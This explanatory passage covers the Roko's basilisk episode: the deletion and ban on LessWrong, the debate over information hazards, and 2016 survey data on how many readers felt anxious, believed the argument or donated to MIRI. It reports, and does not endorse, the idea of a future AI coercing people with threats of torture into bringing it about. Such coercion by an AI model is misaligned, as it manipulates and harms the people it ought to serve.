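Roko's post mentioned that the idea had worried one person at SIAI so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours. *dont read this post* (Singler, 2016) quotes a LessWrong notice saying that the original post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The notice said this was reason enough to shut down the discussion, even if everything in the post was false, and told people to drop the subject.

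According to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky considered the basilisk a potential information hazard, meaning information that could harm people if it spread, and banned discussion of it for five years, until 2015. If fear is itself a harm, the basilisk can be an information hazard even if it could never work.

Sunstein's evidence that discussing a remote danger makes people more afraid of it gives the ban some support. He suggests that a government that wants to calm people may do better to change the subject than to quote probabilities. But deleting a post is conspicuous, and a frightened reader could take it as a sign that the site's founder thought the danger was real. The ban also kept other users from explaining on the site why the danger probably wasn't real, and it failed to keep the idea quiet. By 2016, 73% of the people who answered a question about the basilisk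 in a LessWrong survey knew what it was.

According to Wikipedia, people later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential. The best figures come from a survey described in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The survey asked whether people had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 8.8% said yes, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said no.

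The question covered even a moment's anxiety, so the survey also asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to three months | 19 | 1.3% |
| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% |

About 88% of the people who worried did so for no more than an hour. The analysis gives a figure of 93.8%, but that includes people who never worried. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since 804 people reported some time spent worrying and only 331 said they had ever felt anxious. Some may have counted time they spent puzzling over the argument.

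Far more people had felt anxious than believed in the basilisk. Only 75, or 5.1%, said Roko's argument was correct, so at least 256 of the 331 anxious people did not give that answer. Some of them may have been among the 23% who thought the argument was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions didn't apply. The 5.1% may itself be too high, because eight of the 75 said elsewhere in the survey that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few people will agree with almost anything in a poll.

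Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk. The idea may have given some of them, already prone to worry, something new to worry about. At the time of the survey, 1.8% of respondents were worried about it, and another 3.7% were worried but said they worried about everything.

Respondents chose whether to take the survey, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong's readers in general, let alone for everyone who has heard of the basilisk. The survey probably missed anyone the idea had driven away from the site. But few respondents seem to have avoided the subject, since only eight skipped the question about whether they had heard of the basilisk and then answered the question after the basilisk section.

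The survey also gives some indication of whether the fear benefited the AI. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but the analysis suggests this may be because they worried more about AI in general. Their most common donation was $10, far less than all their disposable income. Those who thought the argument correct had given $6,601 in total, about the share expected from a group of that size.

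A survey like this reveals little about the rare people whom such ideas affect severely. Of the 1,518 people who answered its question about how long they had worried about the basilisk, only four said years. In 2025 the New York Times reported that a fear of endless torture had troubled Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved in the same circles as LessWrong's users.
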